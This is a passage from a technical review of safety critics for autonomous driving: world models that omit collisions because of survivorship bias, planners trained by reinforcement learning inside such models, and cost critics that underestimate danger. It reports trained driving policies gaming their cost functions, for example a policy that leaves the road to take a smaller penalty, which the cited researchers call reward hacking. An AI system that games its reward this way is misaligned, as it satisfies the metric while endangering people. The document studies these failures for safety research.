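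Together, the world model and the reward function form a risk critic, which can choose between plans on the road or supply the reward while a policy trains. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta et al., 2025) uses a second network as the reward function. This network learned to score driving from videos made in CARLA, a simulator that records collisions and other infractions, and it then scores generated videos of real streets. People can watch the video to see why a plan got its score, which is an advantage over an ordinary trajectory scorer. But if the video leaves out a pedestrian, even a perfect reward function will give a good score to a plan that would hit them.

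### Survivorship bias in driving logs

World models learn what follows a dangerous moment from recorded driving. In the usual datasets, nearly all of these moments end safely, since collisions are rare and the drivers who collect the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias.

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car on 1,000 separate occasions. In 990 cases the driver brakes. The other ten drivers carry on, and three of them hit the pedestrian. A dataset without the three crashes contains seven drivers who carried on and no collisions, so a model that fits it perfectly will estimate the risk of carrying on as zero instead of 30 percent. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would not change the estimate.

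The theorems on exploitable world models show only that a mistaken model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Because of survivorship bias, the pairs most at risk are probably those in which one policy does something dangerous that the recorded drivers avoided or got away with.

### Half a second before impact

To measure the bias, the researchers tested two published video models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam recordings of 100 real accidents from the MM-AU collection. They started each prediction about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before impact. The models received the camera image at that moment and an estimate of the car's actual path, but no information about what other road users would do. A prediction that starts two seconds before impact can reasonably omit the collision, because the other driver may still react, but with half a second left there is rarely time to prevent it.

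At half a second, Vista generated collisions in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. A corrected model, which the researchers call a neutral world model, generated collisions in 86. People judged whether each video contained a collision without knowing which model had produced it. Some of these judgements must have been difficult, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The labellers also recorded why no crash occurred in the other videos. Most often, the car left its intended path, for example by slowing down. In another common failure, the other vehicle matched the car's speed or the whole scene froze, so the gap never closed. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the remaining failures, the other road user changed course or disappeared.

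In one recording, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide. Vista made the van vanish, while GEM brought the car to a stop. In another, the car runs into the back of a slower one. Vista had the car in front keep pace, and GEM had it accelerate away.

A critic scores a plan incorrectly when the car in the world model's video doesn't follow that plan. If the plan is to carry on but the video shows the car braking, the reward function gives carrying on the safety score for braking.

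### Training on accident videos

The neutral model's training data was roughly half nuScenes, a dataset of routine city driving, and half MM-AU. The MM-AU recordings were different from those in the test. Crash clips made up 41 percent of the training samples. Crashes are far rarer on real roads, so the model may be better at recognising an imminent collision than at estimating how probable one is.

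The researchers also changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model is a diffusion model, which learns by reconstructing a clean video from a noisy one. An ordinary loss counts errors equally everywhere in the picture, so the road and the buildings dominate, while a pedestrian who fills a tiny part of the frame hardly matters. The new loss is

L = E[ λ · Σ W · (ẑ − z)² ], with W = 1 + q·A

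where z is the recorded video in compressed form, ẑ is the model's reconstruction, and λ depends on the amount of noise. A is large inside the boxes that mark other road users, and q is 1 for frames where these boxes are available and 0 otherwise. Every part of the picture keeps a weight of at least 1, so the model still learns the background. Because the researchers normalise A over the whole clip, a small pedestrian gets more extra weight per pixel than a lorry that fills the frame.

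The only separate test of the new loss used a different task, in which the model had to move a road user along a prescribed path. The loss helped there, especially with pedestrians. It is unclear how much of the improvement on the accident test came from the loss and how much from the accident videos. The comparison also lacks a version of the same network trained on routine driving alone, so other differences from Vista and GEM may have contributed.

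Training on so many crashes might make a model generate collisions in safe scenes too. On 50 collision-free clips from MM-AU, the neutral model generated a collision in 8 percent (four clips), against 2 percent (one each) for Vista and GEM, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1 percent.

These rates are low enough to show that the neutral model does not simply associate dashcam footage with accidents. However, the MM-AU clips come from well before anything abnormal happens in the recording, so they do not test near misses, where a false collision is most likely.

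Even a false-collision rate of 1 percent would produce many false alarms on the road. American drivers average one police-reported crash every 533,000 miles. At 30 miles an hour, a car would take about 16 million four-second clips to cover that distance, so there would be about 160,000 imaginary collisions for each real one. Many would not affect the car's choice, since the critic might predict a collision for every candidate or for one the car would have rejected anyway. The others could cause needless braking or swerving, which has its own risks.

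### Choosing between two plans

To test the models as critics, the researchers combined each one with the same reward function, which has the structure of PDMS:

R = S × (5·TTC + 5·P + 2·C) / 12

An object detector finds road users in the generated video, and camera geometry converts their positions into distances. S is 1 if no road user comes within half a metre of the car during the four seconds. Otherwise it is t/8, where t is the time in seconds of the first such approach, so a predicted collision after two seconds cuts the score to a quarter. TTC measures how long the car keeps at least a metre of clearance, and C measures comfort.

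P rewards progress when the road is clear and slowing down when there is a hazard. The critic checks for a hazard by generating a future in which the car carries on as before. A world model that underpredicts collisions can therefore distort the score twice, because the critic misses the collision and P then rewards progress instead of slowing down.

The first test used 200 NAVSIM scenes and two existing planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA. The researchers chose scenes in which one planner's trajectory scored above 0.9 and the other's below 0.2. Each planner had the higher score in half of the scenes. Selecting trajectories with Vista gave an average PDMS of 0.637, and selecting them with the neutral model gave 0.783. A perfect selector would have scored 0.959.

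Choosing at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58, depending on how bad the failed trajectories were. By the same reasoning, Vista picked the better trajectory in roughly 58 to 66 percent of scenes, and the neutral model did so in 77 to 82 percent. The gain would be smaller in ordinary traffic, where both planners usually succeed, so the choice matters less.

The second test used camera images from a research van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. In six trials, a person pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path while a human driver approached at low speed and braked. The researchers picked five moments before each crossing and five during it, giving 60 decisions between carrying on and braking. They counted the driver's own action as correct:

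| Correct decisions | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (carry on) | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| During the crossing (brake) | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Vista did little better than a rule that always carries on, which would get every decision right before the crossing and none during it. In one example, Vista predicted that the dummy would stay at a constant distance from the van, and it rated carrying on at 0.75 and braking at 0.59. The neutral model rated them at 0.06 and 0.98. The neutral model made three errors, all at the last moment before the dummy began to cross, when it chose to brake early.

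The 60 decisions come from only six crossings, so they are not independent. Neither model drove the van. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video, which is far too slow for driving.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a bound that helps to explain these choices. Let J(a) be the value a model predicts for an action a, J*(a) its actual value, and e(a) = J(a) − J*(a) the model's error. If the model chooses â when the best action is a*, the loss is

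J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*)

This follows because the chosen action's predicted value is at least as high as the best action's. Survivorship bias is harmful here because it makes the model overrate carrying on much more than it overrates braking.

A critic that detects danger more accurately doesn't necessarily produce safer driving. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a language-guided driving system with a learned world model that warns it about dangerous actions. In replayed traffic, the paper reports, the model caught 93 percent of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10 percent of safe ones. A simple rule, which assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction, caught about as many but raised false alarms for 17 percent. Yet the world model brought no visible reduction in collisions. The car crashed in 2.8 percent of episodes when using the world model and in 1.8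 percent when using the rule. The difference could be chance, since it comes from ten episodes in which the car crashed only when using the world model and five in which it crashed only when using the rule.

Tests of Vista show that it leaves some collisions out of its predictions and makes bad choices when one of two given plans leads to such a collision. The plans came from independent planners or from the researchers, and choosing between two options puts very little optimisation pressure on a critic. No policy had learned to seek out the situations in which Vista omits the collision.

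### Training a planner inside a world model

In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this because they use reinforcement learning to train planners on a world model's predictions. They call world models' tendency to predict safe outcomes "optimistic bias". A model given a path aimed at a pedestrian may make the pedestrian vanish, and a model given a path across a lawn may turn the grass into asphalt.

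Their world model predicts a three-dimensional grid of 40-centimetre cells for the next three seconds and labels each cell as empty or as part of something, such as a car or building. The planner is trained with GRPO, using 64 trajectories per scene for DiffusionDrive. The world model predicts what follows each trajectory, and the reward function checks, for example, whether the planner's car overlaps with any other road user's cells. Another term in the objective keeps the planner close to its original behaviour.

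To correct the bias, Yan and colleagues create synthetic failures from safe recordings. They pick a target, such as a point just off the road, a wall or the expected position of another car, and bend the car's path towards it:

position at step k = (1 − γ) × position if it kept going + γ × position on course for the target, with γ = (k/K)²

With K = 6 half-second steps, the target gets a quarter of its full weight after 1.5 seconds and all of it after 3 seconds, so the car moves into the failure gradually instead of jerking towards it. The recorded surroundings are then shifted to match the car's new position. Other road users keep their recorded motion, even when the car is about to hit them.

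They also made two changes to the world model. One emphasises the part of the scene along the planned path, so that the model is less likely to ignore an obstacle there. The other penalises the model if the predicted car leaves its assigned path, the most common failure in the accident test. The results for DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM were:

| Training after imitation | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 88.1 |
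| Reinforcement learning in the uncorrected world model | 85.3 |
| With synthetic failures in the world model's training data | 89.1 |
| With the two model changes as well | 89.3 |
| With the full reward function as well | 89.8 |

Training in the uncorrected world model lowered the planner's PDMS by 2.8 points, whereas training in the model corrected with synthetic failures raised it by 1.0. This result is consistent with exploitation, but a model that is merely inaccurate could also lower PDMS by giving the planner noisy rewards. Yan and colleagues do not report whether the planner's reward in the uncorrected model rose as its PDMS fell, or whether its new trajectories led into obstacles that the model had removed. Comparing predicted and official scores throughout training would help distinguish the two explanations.

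In the supplementary material, *AD-R1* (2026) reports that removing the rewards for progress and speed reduced PDMS to 76.8, even with the corrected world model. A low score can therefore also result from the reward function, so it is not enough to show that a planner has exploited errors in the world model.

The full method reduced the share of scenes with a collision only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.6 percent, and the share returned to 1.8 percent when the researchers removed the safety penalties. The planner's scores improved more for staying on the road, from 96.2 to 97.5, and for making progress, from 82.2 to 84.8. The method also raised the PDMS of another planner, ReCogDrive, from 86.5 to 91.9. In earlier work, a version of ReCogDrive trained with reinforcement learning had reached 90.8.

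Although the paper's title calls the training "closed-loop", these NAVSIM results are for single plans, and such gains can reverse in a closed loop.

The planner scored highest when synthetic failures made up 20 percent of the world model's training samples, with a PDMS of 89.8, compared with 88.2 at 10 percent and 87.4 at 50 percent. At 50 percent, the world model predicted failures slightly better than at 20 percent but represented the rest of the scene less accurately, and the planner performed worse than it had before reinforcement learning. The row for 0 percent is hard to interpret because it lists a PDMS of 85.3 with accuracy figures for a world model called DOME, whereas the main paper attributes that PDMS to a different model, I²-World.

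Testing a trained planner in the same world model would not reveal the problem, because any collision the model left out during training could also be missing from the test. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model used to train a policy "cannot by itself certify it". AD-R1 avoids this by using NAVSIM for the final test.

### Other sources of failure data

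Besides accident videos and edited recordings, a simulator can supply the missing outcomes. Yang and colleagues added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to about four million clips of real driving. Some of the CARLA clips show a car with randomly chosen steering and speed. The added data also made the model follow the requested motion more closely on real streets. On ordinary human trajectories from a dataset the model had not seen, the mismatch between requested and generated motion fell from 1.18 to 0.86. The recorded videos themselves score 0.58 on this measure.

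*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) combines simulated crashes with hazardous scenes made by a video generator, starting from 10,000 ordinary driving clips. This gives more variety than a simulator alone, but if the generator learned mostly from safe endings, it could pass that bias on to the new model. Xiaomi's team checks the prompts for physical consistency and reviews the videos by hand before training.

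Qu and colleagues stage failures in simulation with partly trained drivers and scripted mistakes, such as braking too late. A more skilled driving policy labels every moment with what the car should have done. From this data, their world model learns both the result of a mistake and how to recover from it.

Data with more crashes can introduce another error. Drivers often brake hard just before an accident, so a risk critic can learn that braking itself is dangerous. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues make a copy of each recorded action sequence with harder braking and penalise the critic whenever it rates the copy as riskier:

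penalty = max(0, risk with harder braking − risk as recorded)

The penalty removes a false association, but it assumes that harder braking never raises the risk, which is wrong if a lorry is following closely. In CARLA, the planner sees only about eight metres of road behind the car, so it would often miss this exception.

### Prediction and counterfactuals

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that most world models do not predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently, although developers often describe their output as this kind of counterfactual. Suppose a recording shows a red car pulling out of a side street, and an investigator asks what would have happened if the test car had accelerated. The red car would still have pulled out. But a world model usually receives only the new action and the images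 from before the red car appeared, so it may generate a plausible video with no red car.

In their notation, H is the shared history, F⁺ is the rest of the recording, and a′ is the alternative action. The model samples a future from

p(Y | H, a′)

while the investigator's question requires

p(Y under a′ | H, F⁺)

To measure the gap, Zhang and colleagues ran 186 short scenes in CARLA three times each: first as originally driven, then with the same events but a different action by the test car, and finally with that different action but without the key event. They then scored generated videos on a scale where 0 matches the third run and 1 matches the second. Vista scored 0.38 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31, so both were closer to the run without the event.

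Next, they projected the later part of the recording into the new camera position and had the same models fill in the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. When they used images from half a second too early, the scores stayed near those of the ordinary predictions, which suggests that the models had lacked information about the specific event. The test covers only one second, during which other road users do not react, and neither model had trained on CARLA's graphics.

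This is a different problem from survivorship bias, although the videos can look alike. Half a second before a crash, the other vehicle is usually visible, so a model that makes it disappear has failed to use its input. A car still hidden in a side street isn't in the input, and the model may have no way to predict it. AD-R1's synthetic failures use the later part of the recording, since they keep the recorded traffic and move only the test car. But when its world model evaluates a planner's trajectory, it has only the history to work from.

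No later recording is available on the road, so ordinary prediction is the right approach. The predictions still have to show hidden dangers as often as they would occur. If there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden car will pull out, a perfect model would show it in one video out of ten. The neutral model's critic generates only one video per candidate, so it would miss that car nine times out of ten. The critic would need 22 videos per candidate to have a 90 percent chance of showing the car at least once, which would take more than eight minutes at the model's current speed.

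## Cost critics that underestimate danger in constrained reinforcement learning

A cost critic predicts the total safety cost that a policy can expect after taking a given action. Its output is a single number, whereas a world model generates videos of possible futures. If a collision has a cost of 10 and follows an action 3 percent of the time, the expected cost of that action is 0.3. Developers use cost critics in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost under a limit.

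### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step t, the policy observes a state and takes an action. It then receives a reward rₜ, such as the distance covered, and a cost cₜ, such as 10 for a collision. The task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where d is the cost limit and γ is the discount factor. Most methods train two critics, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the first sum for a policy that takes action a in state s and then continues as usual, and the cost critic Q_c(s, a) estimates the second.

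A common way to enforce the limit is to combine both quantities in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[Q_r(s, a)] − λ · (E[Q_c(s, a)] − d)

Here π is the policy, and the multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise L at the current price. The second changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Q̂_c − d))

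where Q̂_c is the cost critic's average estimate and η is a small step size. If the estimate is above the limit, the price rises and the policy becomes more cautious. If the estimate is below the limit, the price falls and the policy can pursue more reward.

The second update makes the method sensitive to errors that would be harmless in a reward critic. If the reward critic overestimates every action by 5, the policy update doesn't change, because the differences between actions are still right. If the cost critic underestimates every action by 2, the differences are also right, but the second update compares the estimate itself with a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 and a true cost of 2.5, the estimate is 0.5, so the penalty weight on danger falls while the policy is breaking the limit.

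Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a slight error can push the multiplier the wrong way if the true cost is close to the limit. Reward estimates can be far from the true values and still improve the policy, as long as they put the actions in the right order. (This is a simplification, since the size of the reward differences also matters when the policy weighs reward against cost.)

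### From unbiased errors to low estimates

Cost critics tend to err on the dangerous side even when their errors average zero. Let Q̂_c(s, a) be the true cost Q_c(s, a) plus an error with mean zero. Then

E[min over a of Q̂_c(s, a)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a)

This is the selection effect from the trajectory examples, but a cost critic also learns from its own estimates. In the simplest version, its training target for an action is

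c + γ · min over a′ of Q̂_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. An estimate that is too low at one step therefore lowers the target for the step before.

Suppose a car makes two decisions in a row, each with three options. All three first options lead to the same second decision, and every option has a true expected cost of 2. The cost arises only after the second decision and is not discounted. The critic's error for each option is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its estimate for each option at the second decision is 1 or 3.

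The lowest of these three ratings is 3 only if all three errors are positive, which happens one time in eight. Its average is

(1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × 1 = 1.25

This value, 1.25, becomes the average target for the first decision. The critic makes new errors there, and the lowest rating is again 0.75 below the target on average, so it averages 0.5. If the limit is 1, the car's true cost of 2 is twice the limit, but its estimated cost is only half the limit.

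This bias is also smaller when one option is clearly safest. If every step added the same bias b, the total would approach b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.975, that is 40b. The total should be much smaller in real critics, because drives end and some choices have a clearly safest option.

A policy that controls steering and acceleration cannot compare every possible action, so training gradually shifts it towards actions with lower estimated cost whenever λ is above zero. Gao, Ding and colleagues argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) that these small updates also lead to underestimation. The reward adds to the problem, because training will favour a dangerous action that earns a high reward if its estimated cost is within the limit.

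### Estimates against measured costs

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost limit to soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method. Off-policy methods learn from stored experience that includes the actions of earlier versions of the policy. This reduces the amount of data they need, but the critic has to estimate the cost of the current policy's actions from records of other actions. To measure the critic's error during training, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted costs. On both simulated tasks they show, the critic's estimates were far below the measured costs, and the policy exceeded its cost limit.

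Old data is not the only cause. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison for two on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's actions, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. Both consistently underestimated costs across several simulated tasks.

These measurements show that the critic underestimates danger while the policy exceeds its cost limit, but not that the first causes the second. A policy can also exceed its limit because the Lagrange multiplier rises too slowly. Changing only the cost estimate would give better evidence of the cause.

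### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues did this by training several cost critics on the same data with different initial weights. The policy and the multiplier then use an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

Suppose four critics estimate an action's cost at 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.32. If the upper bound is the mean plus k standard deviations, k = 0.5 gives 0.96, just under a limit of 1, while k = 2 gives 1.43, which makes the action look too dangerous. The critics' estimates usually differ most where they have little data, so the margin added to the mean is usually largest there.

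With k set to 0, which removes the margin, the policy broke its limit much more often, and on two navigation tasks it never settled within the limit. Raising k generally lowered the cost, but setting it too high also limited the reward, because the margin excludes some safe policies. Since only k changed, this experiment supports the claim that underestimating cost causes many of the violations.

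To recover the lost reward, Wu and colleagues used an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces λ in the policy update with

λ̃ = max(0, λ + w · (Q_UCB − d))

where w is a fixed positive number. With λ = 3, w = 10 and d = 1, an estimate of 1.2 raises the price to 5 at once, and an estimate of 0.8 lowers it to 1. The ordinary multiplier would take many updates to move that far. The faster response keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. It then collects more data in one region, the critics there start to agree, and the shrinking margin lets the policy move closer to the true limit. With w set to 0, both cost and reward swung widely during training.

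The combined method, called CAL, earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods, with far fewer samples and violations. The main tests used simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles or keep to a speed limit. Outside simulation, the researchers tested CAL on bidding for online advertising space. In the last two of four weeks, CAL had the lowest violation rate of five methods, but still violated the constraint 17 to 18 percent of the time.

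A more worrying result for driving comes from one navigation task, where the upper bound did not overestimate the cost early in training. The researchers attribute this to how rarely costs occurred. When most of the data contains no cost, all the critics can produce similar estimates that are too low. For any reasonably good driver, collisions are even rarer than costs were in that task.

A margin also has to be applied to the right states. Gao and colleagues store the states in which a policy has incurred a cost, and add extra cost to new states according to how closely they resemble the stored ones. When they instead added a constant to every state, the policy earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

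An earlier method builds the pessimism into the critic's training. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. They add this term to the loss that training minimises:

α · (E_data[Q_c] − E_π[Q_c])

The first average covers actions in the stored data, and the second covers actions that the current policy would take in the same states. Minimising the term lowers the estimated risk of the stored actions and raises that of the policy's actions. If an action is common in both, the two effects roughly cancel. If the policy favours an action that the data lacks, the estimated risk of that action goes up, so the penalty applies where the policy is most likely to exploit an error.

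The robot also uses the critic while acting. At each step, it draws 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. This brings back the selection effect, which the critic's pessimism must offset. In five simulated tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods. Some failures occurred even when the allowed probability of failure was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Stricter limits also made the robot learn the task more slowly.

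### Three traffic scenarios

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies these ideas to driving. Its method, COX-Q, trains five cost critics, each of which predicts a distribution of possible total costs instead of an average. COX-Q also restricts exploration, which normally shifts the policy's actions in a direction expected to increase reward. When the car is already over its cost limit, COX-Q removes any part of that shift that would raise the estimated cost.

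The researchers tested it in SMARTS, a closed-loop traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the car. In one scenario, the car must overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway. In the other two, it turns left across traffic at an unsignalled intersection or T-junction, then changes lane. The policy sets the car's acceleration and steering rate four times a second, and the car has 60 seconds to reach the goal. It earns 1 point per metre and 30 for arriving. If it collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side, it loses 10 points and the run ends.

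After 512,000 training steps, each method drove 2,000 test runs per scenario:

| Method | Overtaking: collisions | Overtaking: timeouts | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: timeouts | T-junction: collisions | T-junction: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 331 | 0 | 183 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| SACLag | 194 | 2 | 33 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| CAL | 186 | 1 | 23 | 1 | 36 | 17 |
| TQC-ORAC | 97 | 887 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 86 |
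| COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 5 |

SACLag is a version of SAC-Lagrangian, so comparing it with CAL gives some idea of what Wu and colleagues' changes contribute in traffic. CAL had about a third fewer collisions than SACLag at the two junctions but only slightly fewer when overtaking. It also eliminated the serious rule violations, of which SACLag had 18 at the intersection and 24 at the T-junction. The benefit of a pessimistic critic may be larger than these differences suggest, because the paper describes its SACLag baseline as already using some conservative cost learning.

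None of the methods came close to the cost limit of 0.01 per drive. Each unsafe event adds 10 to the cost, so the limit allows one event in 1,000 drives. COX-Q had about 52 unsafe events per 1,000 drives when overtaking, 7 at the intersection and 11 at the T-junction, counting collisions, leaving the road and rule violations. The researchers set the limit near zero to push every method towards the lowest cost it could reach. They attribute the poor overtaking results partly to the simulator, where other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling.

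Each method was trained only once because training takes so long, so another run might rank them differently. Even for these particular policies, the difference in collisions between COX-Q and TQC-ORAC is small enough to be chance. COX-Q also caused 4,582 unsafe events while learning the three scenarios, compared with 3,958 for CAL and 10,641 for TQC-ORAC, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

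Li and colleagues reported how far the critics' estimates were from the true costs in robot navigation, but not in traffic. In navigation, the critics underestimated costs early in training, and the policies broke their limits in the same period. Li and colleagues conclude from this that underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are rare. The driving results fit that explanation but don't show that low estimates caused the other methods' collisions.

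### Costs that a policy can trade against each other

Even a perfect cost critic can lead to bad driving if the costs are badly chosen. Li and colleagues first gave collisions a higher cost than other violations, as many driving studies do. Their cars drove off the road to get the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid the collision. The researchers call this "reward-hacking".

Suppose leaving the road costs 2 and a collision costs 10. If staying on the road carries a 50 percent chance of a collision, its expected cost is 5, so leaving the road has the lower expected cost. Slowing down several seconds earlier would have avoided both costs, but a policy must take a whole series of correct actions to discover this. Li and colleagues saw the problem most clearly in situations like this. Giving every event the same cost removes the incentive to leave the road, but the costs then no longer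 reflect how much worse a fatal crash is than a wheel on the verge, which is part of the true hazard.

Li and colleagues also tried costs based on time-to-collision and on a risk field, which assigns a level of danger to the space around the car. Both sped up learning at first but led to worse final performance. They suggest that these measures cover only certain kinds of conflict and may keep the policy from finding better solutions. They do not describe this as hacking, and they give no figures for these trials.

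### Taking the worst of several critics

A designer can use the highest estimate in the ensemble instead of adding a margin to the average. In the example with three options and errors of +1 or −1, the lowest rating was 0.75 too low on average. If two independent critics rate each option and the higher rating counts, the lowest of the three results is only 0.16 too low on average. With four critics, it is 0.65 too high. Adding critics therefore makes the estimates more pessimistic and the policy more cautious, even if the designer adds them for accuracy.

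Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the highest cost estimate from an ensemble to check a trained policy's actions as it runs. The system tracks how much of its cost budget remains. For continuous control, it draws eight actions from the policy and makes an action less likely to be chosen if its highest cost estimate exceeds the remaining budget. With 3 units left and an estimate of 5, for example, the action gets a weight of e⁻², or about 0.14, compared with 1 for an action within the budget.

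The tests used simulated navigation and running robots, not cars. In a simple navigation task, the check cut average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised average return from 0.62 to 0.90. For one running robot, cost fell by 81 percent, but return also fell by 39 percent. Kwon and colleagues link this to errors in the system's learned predictions, which were largest for that robot.

The system exceeded its budget mostly when the budget was close to zero, since even a small error in the estimate then matters. A driving system's collision budget would always be close to zero. The paper proves a bound on how the safety margin changes from one step to the next, but states that the bound does not certify safety over a whole run.

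### The car that will not move

The main objection to pessimistic critics is that they can produce a car that avoids danger by not completing its task. TQC-ORAC had the fewest collisions when overtaking, but it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 runs. It may often have stayed safely behind the slow vehicle instead of passing it. Of the 1,113 runs that did not time out, 9 percent had an unsafe event, compared with 5 percent for COX-Q.

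*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some of the methods it tested lower their costs by staying in safe but unproductive regions. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), Tao, Xiong and colleagues raise cost estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions, but warn that requiring complete safety at every step could deadlock a system.

However, the SMARTS results do not support blaming the critics alone. Li and colleagues gave TQC-ORAC and COX-Q the same kind of critics to isolate the effect of exploration, and COX-Q had no timeouts when overtaking. TQC-ORAC steers its exploration towards low estimated cost, so it may have gathered too little experience of successful overtaking. This explanation is tentative because each method was trained only once.

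The objection is strongest against pessimism that doesn't change with evidence, such as a large constant added to every cost. A margin based on disagreement can shrink as the critics train on more data, so the policy can become less cautious over time. But a car that never overtakes collects no data on overtaking, and its margin for that manoeuvre may never shrink.

### Errors that an ensemble shares

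A margin based on disagreement protects against an error only if the critics disagree about it. Critics that train on the same data often make the same mistakes. For n critics whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) gives the expected squared error of their average as

(1 + ρ(n − 1)) · σ² / n

If five critics have independent errors with σ = 1, their average is typically off by 0.45 and the standard deviation between the critics is about 0.89. With k = 0.5, the value CAL uses on most tasks, the margin is 0.45, about the size of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average roughly doubles to 0.92, while the standard deviation between the critics falls to 0.40. The margin therefore shrinks by more than half, to 0.20.

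How the critics are trained affects their independence. According to *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), training all members of an ensemble on one shared pessimistic target can make their estimates more optimistic. CAL avoids this problem because each of its cost critics computes its own target, although all learn from the same stored experience. Li and colleagues name shared errors as the main limitation of COX-Q. Its critics receive very similar training signals, so their estimates may be too similar in situations just outside their data.

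*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds random noise during training to keep the reward critics in an ensemble different from one another, so the comparison does not show whether noise would help cost critics in the same way.

More variety among the networks cannot supply outcomes that are missing from the data. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines predicted cost with ensemble disagreement into a warning signal for a driving policy, and such a signal works only if at least one of the two is high. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the dataset left out every crash. Five critics that fit this data perfectly would all predict zero cost for carrying on, so their disagreement would also be zero and no value of k would add a margin.

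## Training with a danger signal or a safety filter in the loop

A cost critic that learns only from collisions gets little training signal until the car crashes. Many developers therefore train policies on a graded danger signal, which has a value at every moment. Others run a safety filter during training and let the policy learn from the filter's corrections.

There is a strong case for graded signals, which can reveal differences in risk with far less data than crash counts. Suppose one way of passing a cyclist causes a crash once in 1,000 passes and another causes a crash twice in 1,000. A developer who counted only crashes would need about 23,500 passes of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with about 70 crashes in total. If the riskier manoeuvre consistently leaves less room, measuring the clearance could reveal the difference within a few dozen passes,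 probably without any crash.

A graded signal also comes earlier than a collision penalty, which arrives only at impact and leaves the learning algorithm to work out which of the preceding actions caused the crash. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) add in *DriveVLM-RL* that real cars cannot be allowed to learn by crashing. They also argue that simple distance measures are not enough, because a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road can be equally far from the car.

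### Risk fields

In July 2026, Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, proposed a risk field that adds up, for each point around the car, the risks from obstacles, lane position, road boundaries and discomfort. For a nearby vehicle, the obstacle risk is

R = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × (1 + λ·Δv)

where d is the distance to the vehicle, Δv is the relative speed, and σ and λ set how far the risk extends and how much speed matters. With σ = 10 metres, λ = 0.1 and a relative speed of 5 m/s, the risk is 0.20 at 20 metres, 0.91 at 10 metres and 1.32 at 5 metres. A collision penalty would be zero at all three distances. The policy's reward subtracts the field's value at each step, along with separate penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

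Liu lists collision rate among the evaluation metrics but gives no collision figures. Liu instead reports training curves for reward, success rate, route completion and speed, and the method outperforms its baselines on most of them. The reward includes the risk field, so a higher reward is not independent evidence of safety. The success rate is better evidence because it counts drives that finish without a terminal failure, but it doesn't separate collisions from other failures. Early progress on these curves can also mislead, as it did with the risk field in the COX-Q experiments.

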